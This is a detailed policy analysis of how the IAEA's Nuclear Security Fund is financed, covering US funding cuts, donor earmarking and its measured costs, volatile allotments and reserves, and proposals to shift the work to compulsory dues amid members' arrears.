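Before American voluntary money reaches the IAEA, Congress appropriates it, the State Department or another agency commits it to a recipient, and the Treasury pays it. Money that Congress appropriates may therefore never be paid. For fiscal year 2025, Congress provided $437 million in an account for voluntary contributions to international organisations. The administration committed none of it, and Congress cancelled the entire amount in July 2025, according to the Center for Global Development.

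Most of the IAEA's voluntary money from the United States comes from a different account, for nonproliferation, counter-terrorism and mine clearance, which has fared better than the one that supported bodies such as the UN Development Programme. Congress sustained its funding for fiscal year 2026, according to USGLC's *FY26 International Affairs Budget Analysis* (2026), a review by a coalition that campaigns for spending on diplomacy and aid. The group of security accounts it belongs to received $8.9 billion, 45 percent more than the administration had requested. Members of the House also introduced a resolution on the agency's role in nuclear security, U.S. House of Representatives' *119 HRES 1210*, which mentions the fund by name, but a resolution of this kind provides no money.

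So Congress was willing to pay, but it is less clear what the administration did with the money, and the signs are mostly discouraging. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, September 2026) reviewed American funding of international bodies in fiscal year 2025 and found that many had lost support, while a few, such as a commission that controls parasites in the Great Lakes, had kept it. On 20 October, in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026), Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wrote about reported limits on funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies, although the State Department had said they served American security. The IAEA is an agency of this type, but its verification work and its security programme draw on different money, so limits on verification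 funding would not show how much the security programme had lost.

There is no published figure for American payments to the fund in 2025 or 2026, so it is impossible to tell whether they left a shortfall or how large it was. A cut might also take time to show, because the fund began 2025 with €67 million in reserve and the agency as a whole was holding €23.1 million that the United States had paid in advance.

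Other donors have not visibly made up for the American cuts. The EU's current contribution started in 2024, before the cuts, and in March 2026 the EU was still discussing its next one. Canada's new agreement dates from March 2026 but is worth only about C$2 million a year, around 3 percent of the €43 million the agency was seeking from donors for nuclear security in 2026.

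## Measuring what donors' conditions cost

When a large donor cuts its contribution, the agency can fill the gap from other gifts only if their terms allow it, and few gifts to the Nuclear Security Fund are that flexible.

### How tightly donors tie their gifts

An earmark is a donor's condition that its money go only to a named activity, region or purpose. Under the tightest earmarks, a gift pays for a named course in a named country, and if the host government cancels, the agency must ask the donor before using the money elsewhere. The loosest let the agency spend a gift to the fund on anything in the nuclear security programme. The table gives examples between these extremes. Those from the fund's early years come from GAO's 2005 audit.

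| What the donor names | Example | What the agency can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| An activity | Canada's 2026 money for meetings on the security of small reactors | Details of the meetings |
| A country | Canada's 2022 gift for Ukraine | Activities within the country |
| A region | Early gifts for Russia and other former Soviet states | Countries and activities within the region |
| A subject | $9.95 million from the US Department of Energy for the security of radioactive material, 2002–2004 | Countries and activities |
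| The security programme | €3.9 million in 2024 | Subjects, countries and activities |

Researchers use the word "earmarked" more broadly. Reinsberg, Heinzel and Siauwijaya, in *Tracking earmarked funding to international organizations*, separate core money, which leaves an organisation to decide how to pursue its mandate, from earmarked money, which donors restrict to themes, sectors, countries or projects. By that definition every gift to the Nuclear Security Fund is earmarked, because even the most flexible one cannot pay for reactor safety or cancer treatment. Research comparing earmarked with core money is therefore more useful for comparing the whole fund with dues than for judging whether loosely tied gifts do better than tightly tied ones.

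### Why donors attach conditions

Governments have to account to parliaments and auditors for the money they give. A government that ties its gift to a particular use can claim and publicise particular results, but if it pays into a common pool, nobody can trace what its share bought. In development aid, earmarked money grew from almost nothing in 1990 to about half of international organisations' resources in 2020, and *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) gives this pressure to account for results as one of the causes.

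Conditions also give a government more control than it has as one member among many. Members decide together how to spend dues, and the majority can outvote a government that disagrees, whereas a donor with a tied gift negotiates with the agency on its own. Heinzel and colleagues, citing research by the political scientist Erin Graham and a co-author, argue that donors turned to earmarking as their political differences grew, because it let them assert their own preferences and protect their power.

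Some of the conditions on the fund's early gifts reflected donors' foreign policy. Several countries gave specifically to secure material in the former Soviet Union. Department of Energy officials told GAO that the United States held that governments should provide security equipment directly to one another, not through the IAEA.

Some donors also had reason to doubt that the agency would use a common pool well. In the fund's first years, the US State Department complained that the agency could not track how it used the money or measure the results. The agency built a tracking system, and the United States received its first report in March 2005. A donor that cannot see what a pool achieves may sensibly prefer to pay for things it can count, such as courses or detectors.

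Pressure for conditions may come from an agency's staff as well as its donors. *UN Staff Prefer Earmarked Funds for Their Own Work* summarises a 2026 experiment by Heinzel, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, in which staff of six UN organisations were given randomly assigned descriptions of different kinds of earmarking. Staff clearly preferred money tied to their own area of work. The kind of earmarking made no difference to how much funding they thought their organisation should have. If IAEA staff have the same preference, a computer security specialist may be content with a gift that only computer security can use, even if the agency would be better off without the condition.

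### The share of flexible money

In 2024 the IAEA received €3.9 million in flexible money, which it could use across its security programme, up from €2 million in 2023. The IAEA called this a significant increase, but the flexible share of contributions rose only from 8 percent to 9 percent.

Dividing the flexible money by its share gives total contributions for each year:

- 2024: €3.9 million ÷ 0.09 = about €43 million
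- 2023: €2 million ÷ 0.08 = €25 million

Because the agency rounds its percentages, the true totals could be €41–46 million for 2024 and €24–27 million for 2023. On the central figures, contributions rose by about €18 million, and about nine tenths of the increase came with conditions. If every donor had lifted the conditions on a tenth of its tied money in 2024, the agency would have had twice as much flexible money.

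Allotments fell from €48 million in 2023 to €28 million in 2024, while contributions rose. Allotments can draw on earlier gifts, and in 2023 the agency reallocated money left over from the pandemic. Donors' interest in the training centre also raised the 2023 figure. The contributions for 2024 may include money promised for later years, such as the EU's four-year gift.

The fund's balance supports this explanation. If the agency had taken in €43 million in cash in 2024 and spent €33 million, as it reports, the balance would have risen by about €10 million, but it fell by €1 million. The difference is smaller over the two years combined, with about €68 million in contributions and €76 million in allotments.

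Anyone who quotes the flexible share should therefore use the same measure throughout. Dividing the €3.9 million by the 2024 allotment would give 14 percent, which would make the fund look about 50 percent more flexible than the agency's own figure does.

### Unfunded projects and €67 million in hand

At the end of 2024 the fund held €67 million, about two years' spending at that year's rate. But donors' conditions prevented the IAEA from using this money for the unfunded activities on its January 2025 list. For example, money given for a fellowship programme cannot pay for a mission on transport security, so the mission has to wait until a donor agrees to fund it.

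In 2025, however, the agency was using the €67 million for other work that donors had agreed to support, in line with its approved plans. So the cost of the conditions is not €67 million, and it is probably less than the price of the unfunded projects too.

Suppose donors have given the fund €10 million that can be spent only on training, and the agency needs €2 million for transport security. Without the condition, the agency could move €2 million across, but it would then have €2 million less for training. The condition does harm only if the transport work is worth more than the training it would replace, and the loss is the difference between the two. The case for moving money is stronger if the agency will not need the training money for at least a year, because it could pay for the transport work now and replace the money from later gifts. The condition would then delay the transport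 work without protecting any training.

To measure the loss from donors' conditions, the agency would have to rank its activities, and it had no guidelines for doing so when GAO looked in 2019. It could then report each year how much money with conditions attached had gone to activities that ranked below others it could not fund. Members cannot work out that amount from the reserve or the length of the unfunded list.

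Separating the effect of conditions from a shortage of money would also help. For 2026 the agency is seeking €43 million from donors for nuclear security, about what they contributed in 2024. If they gave that much in 2026 without conditions, the agency could fund roughly its whole plan. But contributions averaged only about €34 million a year in 2023 and 2024, and the same amount in 2026 would leave the agency about €9 million short even without conditions.

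The problem remained a year later. In March 2026 the European Union complained to the Board about the shortfall and said that the trend "must be reversed urgently". At the same meeting the G-77 and China (2026) insisted that member states must determine the agency's security priorities "based on their needs". The group was also still waiting for the next four-year plan, and noted that the agency would keep using the 2022–2025 plan. Neither the European Union nor the G-77 and China asked donors in its statement to loosen their conditions, although this would have helped with both complaints.

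### What auditors found in 2005

The fund has had this problem since it began. GAO's 2005 audit found that donors gave only 2 percent of their contributions without conditions in 2002 and 5 percent in 2003. Voluntary money paid for about 89 percent of the security programme, and the regular budget supplied the other 11 percent, or $1.35 million, which was too little to fill many gaps.

The audit gives the clearest account of the conditions' effects. Agency officials said that some areas of work had received far more than the 2002 plan proposed, while others remained short of money. The agency could not move money that donors had given for the former Soviet Union to Southeast Asia or Latin America, where it also had concerns but little to spend. Concentrating on the former Soviet Union may have been right, given how much nuclear material was there. But the donors made that choice, and the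 agency could not revise it when requests came from elsewhere.

The United States' preferences mattered most because it provided almost 61 percent of contributions from 2002 to 2004. The Department of Energy's $9.95 million for radioactive material was more than a quarter of everything the fund received in those years. But the State Department used part of its money to set up a reserve for unexpected expenses, so even a donor that earmarks most of its gifts can leave some room for unforeseen needs.

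The agency's own rules added to the difficulty. The agency could not spend a donation until it arrived, and 30 percent of the money pledged from 2002 to 2004 did not arrive in the year of the pledge. Its financial regulations also barred it from using donations to pay permanent staff, according to Department of Energy officials. Donors could pay for outside experts instead, but this made the agency more dependent on the United States, which funded most of them. Agency officials called the staffing rule their largest administrative problem in running the programme.

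GAO recommended that the Secretary of State work with the agency and its members to consider whether the programme received enough from the regular budget, and to make voluntary contributions flexible enough to meet its priorities. The State Department generally agreed with the audit's recommendations, and it could loosen the terms of its own contributions without other members' consent.

By 2024 the flexible share had risen to 9 percent. The increase since 2003 may be smaller than it looks, because GAO counted gifts without conditions, whereas the IAEA now counts gifts it can use across the security programme.

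The 2005 auditors could not say how much security the world had lost because of donors' conditions. The IAEA reported how many missions and courses it had held but did not measure whether facilities had become more secure, so nobody could compare the value of a mission in Russia with one in Indonesia.

### Whether earmarking makes organisations work worse

Development banks grade their own projects, so researchers can compare those that use earmarked money with those that do not. Heinzel and colleagues collected grades for 7,571 projects that five organisations approved between 1990 and 2020, most of them from the World Bank. They counted a project as earmarked if any of its money came with conditions. They adjusted for differences between countries, sectors and years, so that a health project in a poor country does not look worse simply because such projects are harder.

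World Bank evaluators grade the Bank's own work on each project from 1 to 6. Earmarked projects scored about 0.07 lower on average, equivalent to one project in fifteen dropping by one grade. Across all five organisations the gap was 0.06. Individually, only the World Bank and the African Development Bank had a statistically clear gap. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, earmarked projects scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance.

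Among some 3,000 World Bank projects, earmarked ones cost about one and a half times as much to supervise, and this rise in costs was much larger than the fall in grades. The two results may be connected, because the Bank seems to prevent some of the loss of quality in ordinary investment projects by assigning more staff time. Grades appear to fall further for loans that go straight into a government's budget, where the Bank has less scope to do this.

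Donors may choose weaker projects for political reasons, which would produce lower grades even if the conditions themselves did no harm. Heinzel and colleagues tried to allow for this by using differences in how often donors earmark each type of loan. This method gives a much larger drop in grades, about 0.47, but it also implies that earmarking makes supervision around twenty times as expensive, which is hard to believe. The method has probably picked up other differences between types of loan, so the smaller estimates are a better guide.

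The Bank performed worse and had higher costs when funding was earmarked. But earmarking had no clear effect on whether projects achieved their aims, and recipients were not measurably worse off.

Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2023) found a similar result for whole organisations in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, which used 64 assessments of 32 development organisations by a network of donor governments. They separated process (how well an organisation plans, manages and learns) from outcomes (whether its results are relevant, efficient and lasting). Organisations with an earmarked share of funding one standard deviation higher (a measure of the typical spread between organisations) scored over a third of a standard deviation lower on process, but their outcome scores were not significantly different.

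Some organisations do well on one measure and badly on the other. The International Organization for Migration, which depends heavily on earmarked money, was among the worst on process and among the best on outcomes. The Asian Development Bank showed the opposite pattern. Causation may also run the other way, because donors may attach more conditions to organisations they already think are badly run. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya tried to correct for this and still found a negative effect on process, but with less statistical certainty.

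Reporting is one likely reason for the weaker processes. In 2016 the World Health Organization prepared 2,301 interim reports and 699 final ones for individual donors, more than eight a day. Staff who write reports and look for the next gift have less time for the work itself. Short-lived gifts also lead to short contracts, which assessors saw as a risk to continuity at UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality. Flexibility is most useful in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, organisations with flexible multi-year funding could quickly shift some of it to health care and hygiene.

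More recent research complicates the case for untied money. In *Core funding and the performance of international organizations*, Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria (2025) studied UN Development Programme projects and argue that those with more core funding did worse on output, the goods and services a project directly delivers, though not on every kind of performance. Donors who specify what they want may be more likely to get it. If so, tying a gift to ten courses would help ensure that the fund delivers them, but would do little to show whether the country needed something else.

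All of this evidence comes from development work. The IAEA's courses and advisory missions are smaller and shorter than World Bank loans, so the extra administration could burden them more.

### Whether donors would give without conditions

Even if a tied gift is worth less than a flexible one, it may be worth more than no gift. A donor that cannot choose the activity might give its money to another organisation or keep it at home. Heinzel and colleagues offer some support for this view, since core funding for development organisations stayed largely stable as earmarked funding grew after 1990. Tied money therefore seems mostly to have added to core money rather than replaced it. But nobody knows whether core funding would have grown if donors had been unable to earmark.

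Suppose supervision takes 10 percent of a flexible gift, leaving 90 percent for the work. If conditions make supervision one and a half times as expensive, it takes 15 percent of a tied gift and leaves 85 percent, so the tied gift buys about 94 percent as much work. An agency that refused all tied gifts would then get more work done only if donors still gave more than about 94 percent of that money without conditions.

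Higher administrative costs are therefore a weak reason to turn money away. A mismatch between donors' choices and members' needs could be a stronger one, but the agency has not measured it. If the mismatch made a tied euro worth only 60 cents of untied money, the agency would gain from refusing conditions as long as it kept more than 60 percent of the money.

The UN's attempt to negotiate for funding with fewer conditions suggests that donors do not give up conditions easily. Under the Funding Compact, governments promised to reduce strict earmarking if UN agencies became more transparent and focused more on results. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya report that agencies made demonstrable reforms and complain that donors have not kept their side. This shows that donors value their conditions, but it does not show that they would stop giving without them.

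Better evidence would come from following individual donors over time. If a government loosens its conditions and still gives the same total, the fund did not need to accept those conditions to get the money. If the government gives less, the fund probably did need to accept them, at least for part of the money. A rule change that applied to every donor at once, such as a requirement to leave a tenth of each gift flexible, would be a still better test. Researchers could then compare each donor's giving before and after, and check whether money that left the fund went to similar work elsewhere. If the IAEA went back to publishing each donor's total, it could also publish how much of that total was flexible.

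It would also help to know whether a donor's own rules require its conditions or the donor simply prefers them. Canada's latest gift comes from its Weapon Threat Reduction Program, according to the Government of Canada's register. Money from that programme could hardly go to cancer treatment, but its purpose seems to cover all work to prevent nuclear theft and sabotage. Canada could therefore probably have given the same sum to the IAEA's entire security programme instead of naming three activities.

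## Planning when income rises and falls

The Nuclear Security Fund's recorded income varies widely from year to year. Its yearly allotment more than tripled in 2020, fell by three quarters in 2021, and more than doubled between 2022 and 2023. Spending has been much steadier, because the agency holds a large reserve and many gifts pay for several years' work. Any harm from unpredictable income is therefore hard to find in yearly totals.

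### Allotments and spending

The IAEA publishes each year's allotment and, from 2020, the percentage of it that the agency spent. Multiplying the two gives spending in euros. In 2022, for example, the agency spent 135 percent of a €20 million allotment, or €27 million.

| Year | Allotment, € million | Spending as a share of allotment | Spending, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28 | – | – |
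| 2020 | 94 | 16% | 15 |
| 2021 | 23 | 107% | 25 |
| 2022 | 20 | 135% | 27 |
| 2023 | 48 | 67% | 32 |
| 2024 | 28 | 116% | 33 |

From 2020 to 2024, allotments varied more than spending relative to their average. Allotments averaged €43 million with a standard deviation of about €27 million, or 65 percent of the average. Spending averaged €26 million with a standard deviation of €6.5 million, or 25 percent. Allotments still varied more without 2020, at 37 percent compared with 12 percent for spending.

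Spending from the fund was low in only one year, 2020, because of the pandemic. Across the whole agency, travel costs fell by 67 percent that year and training costs by 73 percent, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2020* (2021). Spending from the fund then rose every year, including 2022 and 2024, when allotments fell.

The IAEA treats a high ratio of spending to allotment as a sign of efficiency, but an agency could raise this ratio by attracting less money, which makes it a poor measure. In 2023 the ratio halved, even though spending rose by almost a fifth, because the allotment had more than doubled.

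The agency's review of 2025 went to the Board in March 2026. The European Union's statement on the review did not include a figure for the 2025 allotment.

### How the reserve steadies spending

The agency adds unspent income to its reserve and draws on it when donations fall, so spending can stay level through a bad year. If donors cut their payments to €22 million a year and the agency went on spending €33 million, the €67 million it held at the end of 2024 would cover the gap for six years. If donors stopped paying altogether, the reserve would last two years. Donors' conditions on how the money is spent would shorten both periods.

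The size of the reserve seems to be due more to the pandemic than to planning. In 2020, the agency allotted €94 million and spent €15 million. From 2021 to 2024, it allotted €119 million and spent about €117 million, so almost all of the gap since 2020 arose in that first year. A new organisation that copied the fund's design would not start with a similar reserve unless its founders paid for one.

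Much of the reserve is also committed to projects that are still under way. If a donor pays for four years of work at the start, three quarters of the gift will still be in the reserve a year later, even if the work is on schedule. The reserve therefore protects work that donors have already agreed to support, but does less for a government that makes a new request in a year when donations are low.

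### Why the 2020 allotment was so high

The IAEA explains in its review why the 2023 allotment was high, but not why the 2020 allotment was almost twice as high. Two events account for part of the increase. Governments pledged about €18 million at the February 2020 conference, although some of these pledges only confirmed earlier promises, according to the IAEA (2020). The agency was also raising money for the Seibersdorf training centre, and eventually raised a similar sum.

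Even if the agency had allotted all of both sums in 2020, they would explain only about €36 million of a €66 million increase over 2019. The training centre probably accounted for less than its full sum. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2021* (2021) still lists approaching donors for the centre as a goal for the year from July 2020. Some of the conference pledges may also have been for the centre, in which case adding the two sums counts those pledges twice.

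The agency's accounts are strong evidence that donors did not pay €94 million in 2020. If they had, the fund would have gained about €79 million that year, because it spent only €15 million. But the entire agency's cash and investments grew by only €64.8 million. Even after adding back up to €20 million in exchange-rate losses, that would leave about €5 million of growth for all the agency's other funds. Yet nearly all of those funds grew too, and the technical cooperation funds alone recorded €54 million more in revenue than in expenses.

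Revenue figures also cast doubt on a €66 million rise in the security fund's income. The agency recorded €94.5 million in revenue from gifts in 2019 and €111.2 million in 2020 for all its programmes outside technical cooperation, including the Nuclear Security Fund. If the fund's income had risen by €66 million, gifts to the other programmes would have had to fall by about €49 million. This check is weaker than the one based on cash, because the agency sometimes has to record revenue years after a donor pays.

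The high allotment in 2020 most likely reflects how the agency records gifts. A gift for several years can count in full in the first year's allotment, and the agency can also allot money from earlier years. Balances carried forward at the start of a two-year budget are a less likely explanation, because 2022 and 2024 also began two-year budgets and their allotments were among the lowest. Without a list of the 2020 awards, nobody outside the agency can say how much of the €94 million was new.

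The same money can also appear in more than one allotment. Between 2020 and 2024, allotments exceeded spending by about €81 million. If the agency had received all of this money and allotted it only once, the reserve would have held at least that much, even if the fund had been empty at the start. Only €67 million was left, so the agency must have allotted some money twice or before receiving it. The reallocation of unspent pandemic money in 2023 is one likely case.

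### Which swings were real

Until 2025 the IAEA reported the fund's revenue. It then switched to reporting allotments, the money it sets aside for projects (Hiroshima Prefecture, 2026). Allotments fell from €48 million to €28 million in 2024, but contributions rose. In its yearly survey of nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and security, Hiroshima Prefecture mistakenly describes the fall as a sharp decline in new funding. It is also concerned about whether the fund can sustain its work.

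Timing may also explain some of the rise in contributions. If the 2024 total of €43 million includes all of the EU's four-year gift, spreading that gift evenly over the four years lowers the total to about €38 million. That is still about 50 percent more than in 2023, so giving does seem to have risen substantially between the two years. Other multi-year gifts could account for more of the increase, but the agency does not publish their amounts and dates.

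A third estimate comes from the reserve, which fell by €1 million in 2024 while the agency spent €33 million, so about €32 million must have come in. The fund's income for that year was therefore €28 million, €32 million or €43 million, depending on the measure. The €32 million figure is the most useful for deciding whether the agency can pay its staff next year, because it is the closest to cash received. New promises, each spread over the years it covers, would be a better measure of whether donors are losing interest.

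### Where unpredictable income could do harm

The agency may spend the same amount every year and still be unable to plan well. It may put off missions, hire people on short contracts or refuse to promise help more than a year ahead.

Missions are the easiest of these to check. The IAEA lists six missions to review countries' physical protection in 2024, to the United States, Japan, Congo, Rwanda, Zimbabwe and Romania. In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, Laura Holgate (2025), a former American ambassador to the agency, wrongly writes that there were only three that year, down from five or six a year before the pandemic.

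The number of these missions does seem to have dropped in 2025. The IAEA counts five in the twelve months to June 2025, and five of the six in 2024 took place after June, so it apparently held none in the first half of 2025. Hiroshima Prefecture lists two for the whole of 2025, in Kenya and Bangladesh. But a shortage of money need not be the cause, because a mission follows a government's request and takes time to prepare. The agency held a preparatory workshop in Rwanda about nine months before its mission there, and one in Kenya about seventeen months before.

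Holgate also reports that the agency is struggling to offer the full programme of training planned for the Seibersdorf centre. This is plausible, since the centre has no assured operating budget, but the number of events has not fallen much, from 50 in 2024 to 46 in the twelve months to June 2025. Those two periods overlap by half a year, and Holgate does not say how many events a full programme would include.

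The clearest sign of delay is the IAEA's January 2025 list of unfunded work. Hiroshima Prefecture puts it at about €15 million for the security of nuclear material and facilities, €18 million for dealing with material outside official control, and €4 million for programme development and international cooperation. Together this is more than a year's spending. According to the IAEA, member states had identified the activities as priorities over several years, so some have probably waited a long time. The list doesn't prove that unpredictable income caused the delay, because a predictable income that was too small, or tied to other work, would leave the same activities unfunded.

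Unpredictable funding is likely to harm staffing, because an agency can hardly offer a specialist a five-year contract when the gift paying for it lasts two years. Assessors saw short contracts as a risk at UN Women. No comparable evidence has emerged for the IAEA's security division, such as a count of specialists who left when a gift ran out. The agency could check for this problem by publishing the length of its donor-funded contracts alongside the length of the gifts that pay for them.

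There is also little direct evidence about help the agency could not promise, and nobody has published a list of requests it turned down or governments that gave up waiting. Even so, a government whose security plan needs help in three years cannot be sure that the agency will have the money, because the agency carries out its security work "within available resources", a phrase it repeats at the end of its 2025 report. Dues offer little backup, since they cover so little of the programme and the two largest payers increasingly pay late (Carlson and Tilemann 2026).

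### Giving and political attention

According to The Foreign Service Journal, the four Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 brought in money and helped raise the status of the agency's nuclear security office. The summits plausibly increased giving because they gave leaders a deadline and an audience for pledges. However, the journal gives no amounts, and testing this would require the fund's income for each year before, during and after the summits.

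The agency's accounts provide a rough substitute. Gifts for all its programmes outside technical cooperation brought in €130.6 million in 2016, the year of the last summit, but only €98.8 million in 2017. They were about €100 million in 2018 and €94.5 million in 2019. The fall of nearly a quarter after the last summit would fit with summits raising money. But these gifts also paid for safeguards and other work, so the drop may have had nothing to do with nuclear security.

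The groups that were supposed to continue the summits' work have faded. Some of the participating governments set up the Nuclear Security Contact Group in 2016, but Holgate describes it as moribund, and Hiroshima Prefecture found no public information on its recent activities. Most of the summits' joint commitments are dormant too. The United States and Russia suspended another forum, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States launched a replacement with 63 countries in November 2024, but its future is uncertain.

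The IAEA's own ministerial conferences have partly replaced the summits as occasions for governments to pledge money. In 2020 the agency's revenue from gifts outside technical cooperation rose by €17 million, about as much as governments had pledged at that February's conference. This may be a coincidence, since governments often pay pledges later and the revenue figure includes gifts for other programmes.

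Fewer ministers came to the next conference, in May 2024, and members could not agree on its conclusions, according to Holgate. Yet contributions to the fund rose that year, and three donors that had given nothing in the previous five years provided money or gifts in kind. Holgate says the group of donors is shrinking, which fits the longer record of states dropping out but not the increase in donor states between 2023 and 2024. One reason giving can rise when ministers show less interest may be that many gifts come from standing government programmes, whose officials keep renewing them after leaders have turned to other issues.

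Leaders at the 2016 summit knew that one-off pledges were not enough, and their action plan said the agency needed "reliable and sufficient resources". Eleven members of Congress quoted that phrase in a 2026 U.S. House resolution, *H. Res. 1210*, which calls voluntary funding "inherently unpredictable and inconsistent". The resolution nevertheless recommends more support for the voluntary fund and a strategy to attract private donors, and does not propose paying for the work through dues.

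### Attempts to make income steadier

Giving donors better information is the agency's cheapest remedy. Donors who see how their money is used may renew a gift sooner or choose work that lacks funds, and the IAEA says its dashboards are meant to help donors plan. Fewer than half of the fund's donors received dashboards in 2024, and the agency has published no evidence that they changed what anyone gave. Comparing later giving by donors with and without dashboards could mislead, because the agency may have offered them first to its most committed donors. Offering dashboards to the remaining donors in random order would give a fairer test.

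Consulting governments early is meant to match donors' money to the programme before donors decide what to support. For the 2022–2025 plan, consultations began in March 2021 and the Board approved the plan that September. For the 2026–2029 plan, the agency met with members throughout the 12 months to June 2025, before and during the drafting. That plan was late anyway, although disagreements among members could have delayed it under any procedure. There is also little sign yet of a better match, since the flexible share of contributions has barely risen.

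Multi-year agreements have the best record, and the EU is the clearest example. The Council of the European Union adopted decisions in 2013, 2016 and 2020 to support the agency's security work, and extended the second in June 2020, a few months before adopting the third. The EU's current contribution runs to 2027, and officials were already working on the next by March 2026, which makes a gap in funding less likely. The sums are modest, however, at under €2 million a year for the current contribution.

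A multi-year pledge also depends on the donor's budget. Many parliaments approve spending one year at a time and can cancel what they have approved, as the US Congress did in July 2025 with money for other international organisations. Payment in advance is safer for the agency than a pledge to pay in instalments, but the donor can then no longer withhold money if the work goes badly.

Multi-year gifts can make income look less stable while making planning easier. Suppose five donors each give €30 million for five years' work. If all five sign in the same year and the agency records each gift in full at once, its allotments are €150 million in the first year and nothing in the next four. The standard deviation of annual allotments is then 200 percent of the average, but the agency can spend a steady €30 million a year. If one donor signs each year instead, allotments are also a steady €30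 million a year.

The agency is safer when one of its five agreements comes up for renewal each year than when all five start and end together, even though donors give the same total in both cases. If all the agreements end together, a single bad year for donors' budgets could leave the agency with no new money. With one renewal a year, a donor that leaves takes away a fifth of the income, and the agency can rely on the other four agreements while it looks for a replacement.

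## Choosing between voluntary contributions and compulsory dues

Staggered agreements soften the loss of a donor, but any donor can still leave. The usual remedy is to fund nuclear security from compulsory dues. In May 2026 the EU (2026) complained to the IAEA's budget committee that security was still "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding". But by then the agency was also running short of dues, because the members that owed the most were late in paying.

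### How the IAEA divides the bill

The IAEA starts from the scale the United Nations uses for its regular budget. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) bases each country's share for 2025 to 2027 on its national income, with reductions for countries that have heavy debts or a low income per person. Every country pays at least 0.001 percent. The ceiling is 0.01 percent for the least developed countries and 22 percent for all others. The United States is at the 22 percent ceiling, followed by China at 20.0 percent, Japan at 6.9 percent and Germany at 5.7 percent.

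The IAEA then makes its own adjustments, which the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets out for 2026. It charges the largest payer 25 percent instead of 22 and leaves the 21 smallest payers at 0.001 percent each. It multiplies all other UN shares by a single coefficient, so that the total comes to 100 percent:

(100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 74.979 ÷ 77.944 = 0.962

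China's base rate is therefore 20.004 × 0.962, or 19.2 percent, and the United States and China together owe 44.2 percent. For safeguards, some members still pay only 88 percent of their base rate, and 32 others make up the difference. This probably explains why Carlson and Tilemann put the combined American and Chinese share slightly higher, at 45 percent.

If dues also covered the €43.0 million that the agency is seeking from donors for 2026, each member would owe a share set by its base rate, because nuclear security falls outside the safeguards part of the budget.

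| Member | Base rate | Extra dues for nuclear security |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0% | €10.8 million |
| China | 19.2% | €8.3 million |
| Japan | 6.7% | €2.9 million |
| Canada | 2.4% | €1.1 million |
| Nigeria | 0.14% | €62,000 |
| A member at the minimum rate | 0.001% | €430 |

Total dues would rise by 9.8 percent. Canada would pay about as much as it gives under its current agreement with the fund. The 27 EU countries would together owe about €9.2 million, five times the EU's joint gift of €1.8 million a year, though some also give separately. The EU complained about the reliance on donors, but in the same statement it accepted another budget with zero nominal growth, so it was not offering to pay higher dues.

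Dues are slightly more concentrated than in 2021, with a concentration index of about 0.11 on the 2026 base rates. Members could lower the ceiling to make the agency less dependent on the top two. If they capped every share at 10 percent, for example, the other 178 members would have to pay about 43 percent more to keep the total the same.

The IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, may also limit what dues can pay for. Members share the cost of staff, meetings, information and safeguards, but the agency is supposed to use charges and voluntary contributions to cover the materials and equipment it supplies to countries. On a strict reading, dues could pay for a course on detecting smuggled material but not for the detectors the agency lends afterwards.

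### What happens to members that do not pay

Members must pay their dues by 1 January or 30 days after the agency requests them, whichever is later. A member that misses the deadline keeps its vote until its arrears equal everything it owed for the previous two years, but the General Conference can still let it vote after that if the failure to pay was beyond its control. The Conference can also suspend a member that persistently violates the Statute, but Carlson and Tilemann, writing in The Korea Times, treat the loss of the vote as the only sanction for not paying.

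A member assessed 25 percent of the agency's yearly dues can fall behind by almost half of the yearly total and still vote. The United States and China together could owe nearly 90 percent of that total without either losing its vote.

Carlson and Tilemann say the rule has so far been enough to deter prolonged default, but it still allows long delays. By 31 August 2026 the United States had paid the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) nothing for that year and owed $156.2 million plus €102.0 million in total, according to the FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). Its debts from earlier years were about 1.4 times its 2026 dues. A member with arrears on that scale would keep its vote under the IAEA's rule.

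Small payers have lost their votes more often, and the penalty has not always made them pay. In February 1999 the IAEA wrote to tell 37 members that had lost their votes how much each had to pay to vote again. After two rounds of reminders, ten had paid enough and Belarus had agreed to a five-year payment plan, according to the IAEA's *Restoration of Voting Rights* (2000). The other 26 had done neither. Some, such as Afghanistan, may have been unable to pay. Others may have seen little use in a vote at an agency that seldom holds one. Morocco's delegate argued for restoring Afghanistan's vote partly on the ground that there would probably be no vote at that session.

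A government can also end its obligation to pay dues by leaving the IAEA. The Statute lets a member withdraw by written notice, and it then owes dues only through the end of the year in which it withdraws.

### The IAEA's cash shortage of 2025 and 2026

The agency came close to running out of money in September 2023. Members owed it more than €200 million, and Rafael Grossi told the Board that in a month he would be unable to pay salaries "or for the lights". He said that 44 percent of members were in arrears, including the major donors, and that the only similar case had been in 1995 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*). He also thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through that month.

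The next shortage became public in November 2025, when Grossi told the Board that late dues had left the agency seriously short of cash. The EU (2025) replied that all its members had paid in full for 2025 and earlier years. The shortage was therefore caused by other IAEA members, which the EU did not name.

By May 2026, members owed €124.2 million in unpaid dues, nearly a third of the total assessed for 2025. The EU (2026) called the increase unprecedented. No member is charged as much as a third of the total dues in one year, so either several members were behind or one was behind by more than a year.

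The arrears had not yet forced the agency to do less. It used 99.8 percent of its regular budget in 2025, more than in 2024. It must have covered part of this spending with cash it already had, which left it with less in reserve for 2026.

The Secretariat proposed raising the agency's Working Capital Fund, which members advance to pay the bills until dues arrive, to one twelfth of the regular budget. That would be about €37 million on the 2026 assessment, less than a third of the outstanding €124.2 million. The EU supported the increase in May but expected members to discuss the details only in 2027.

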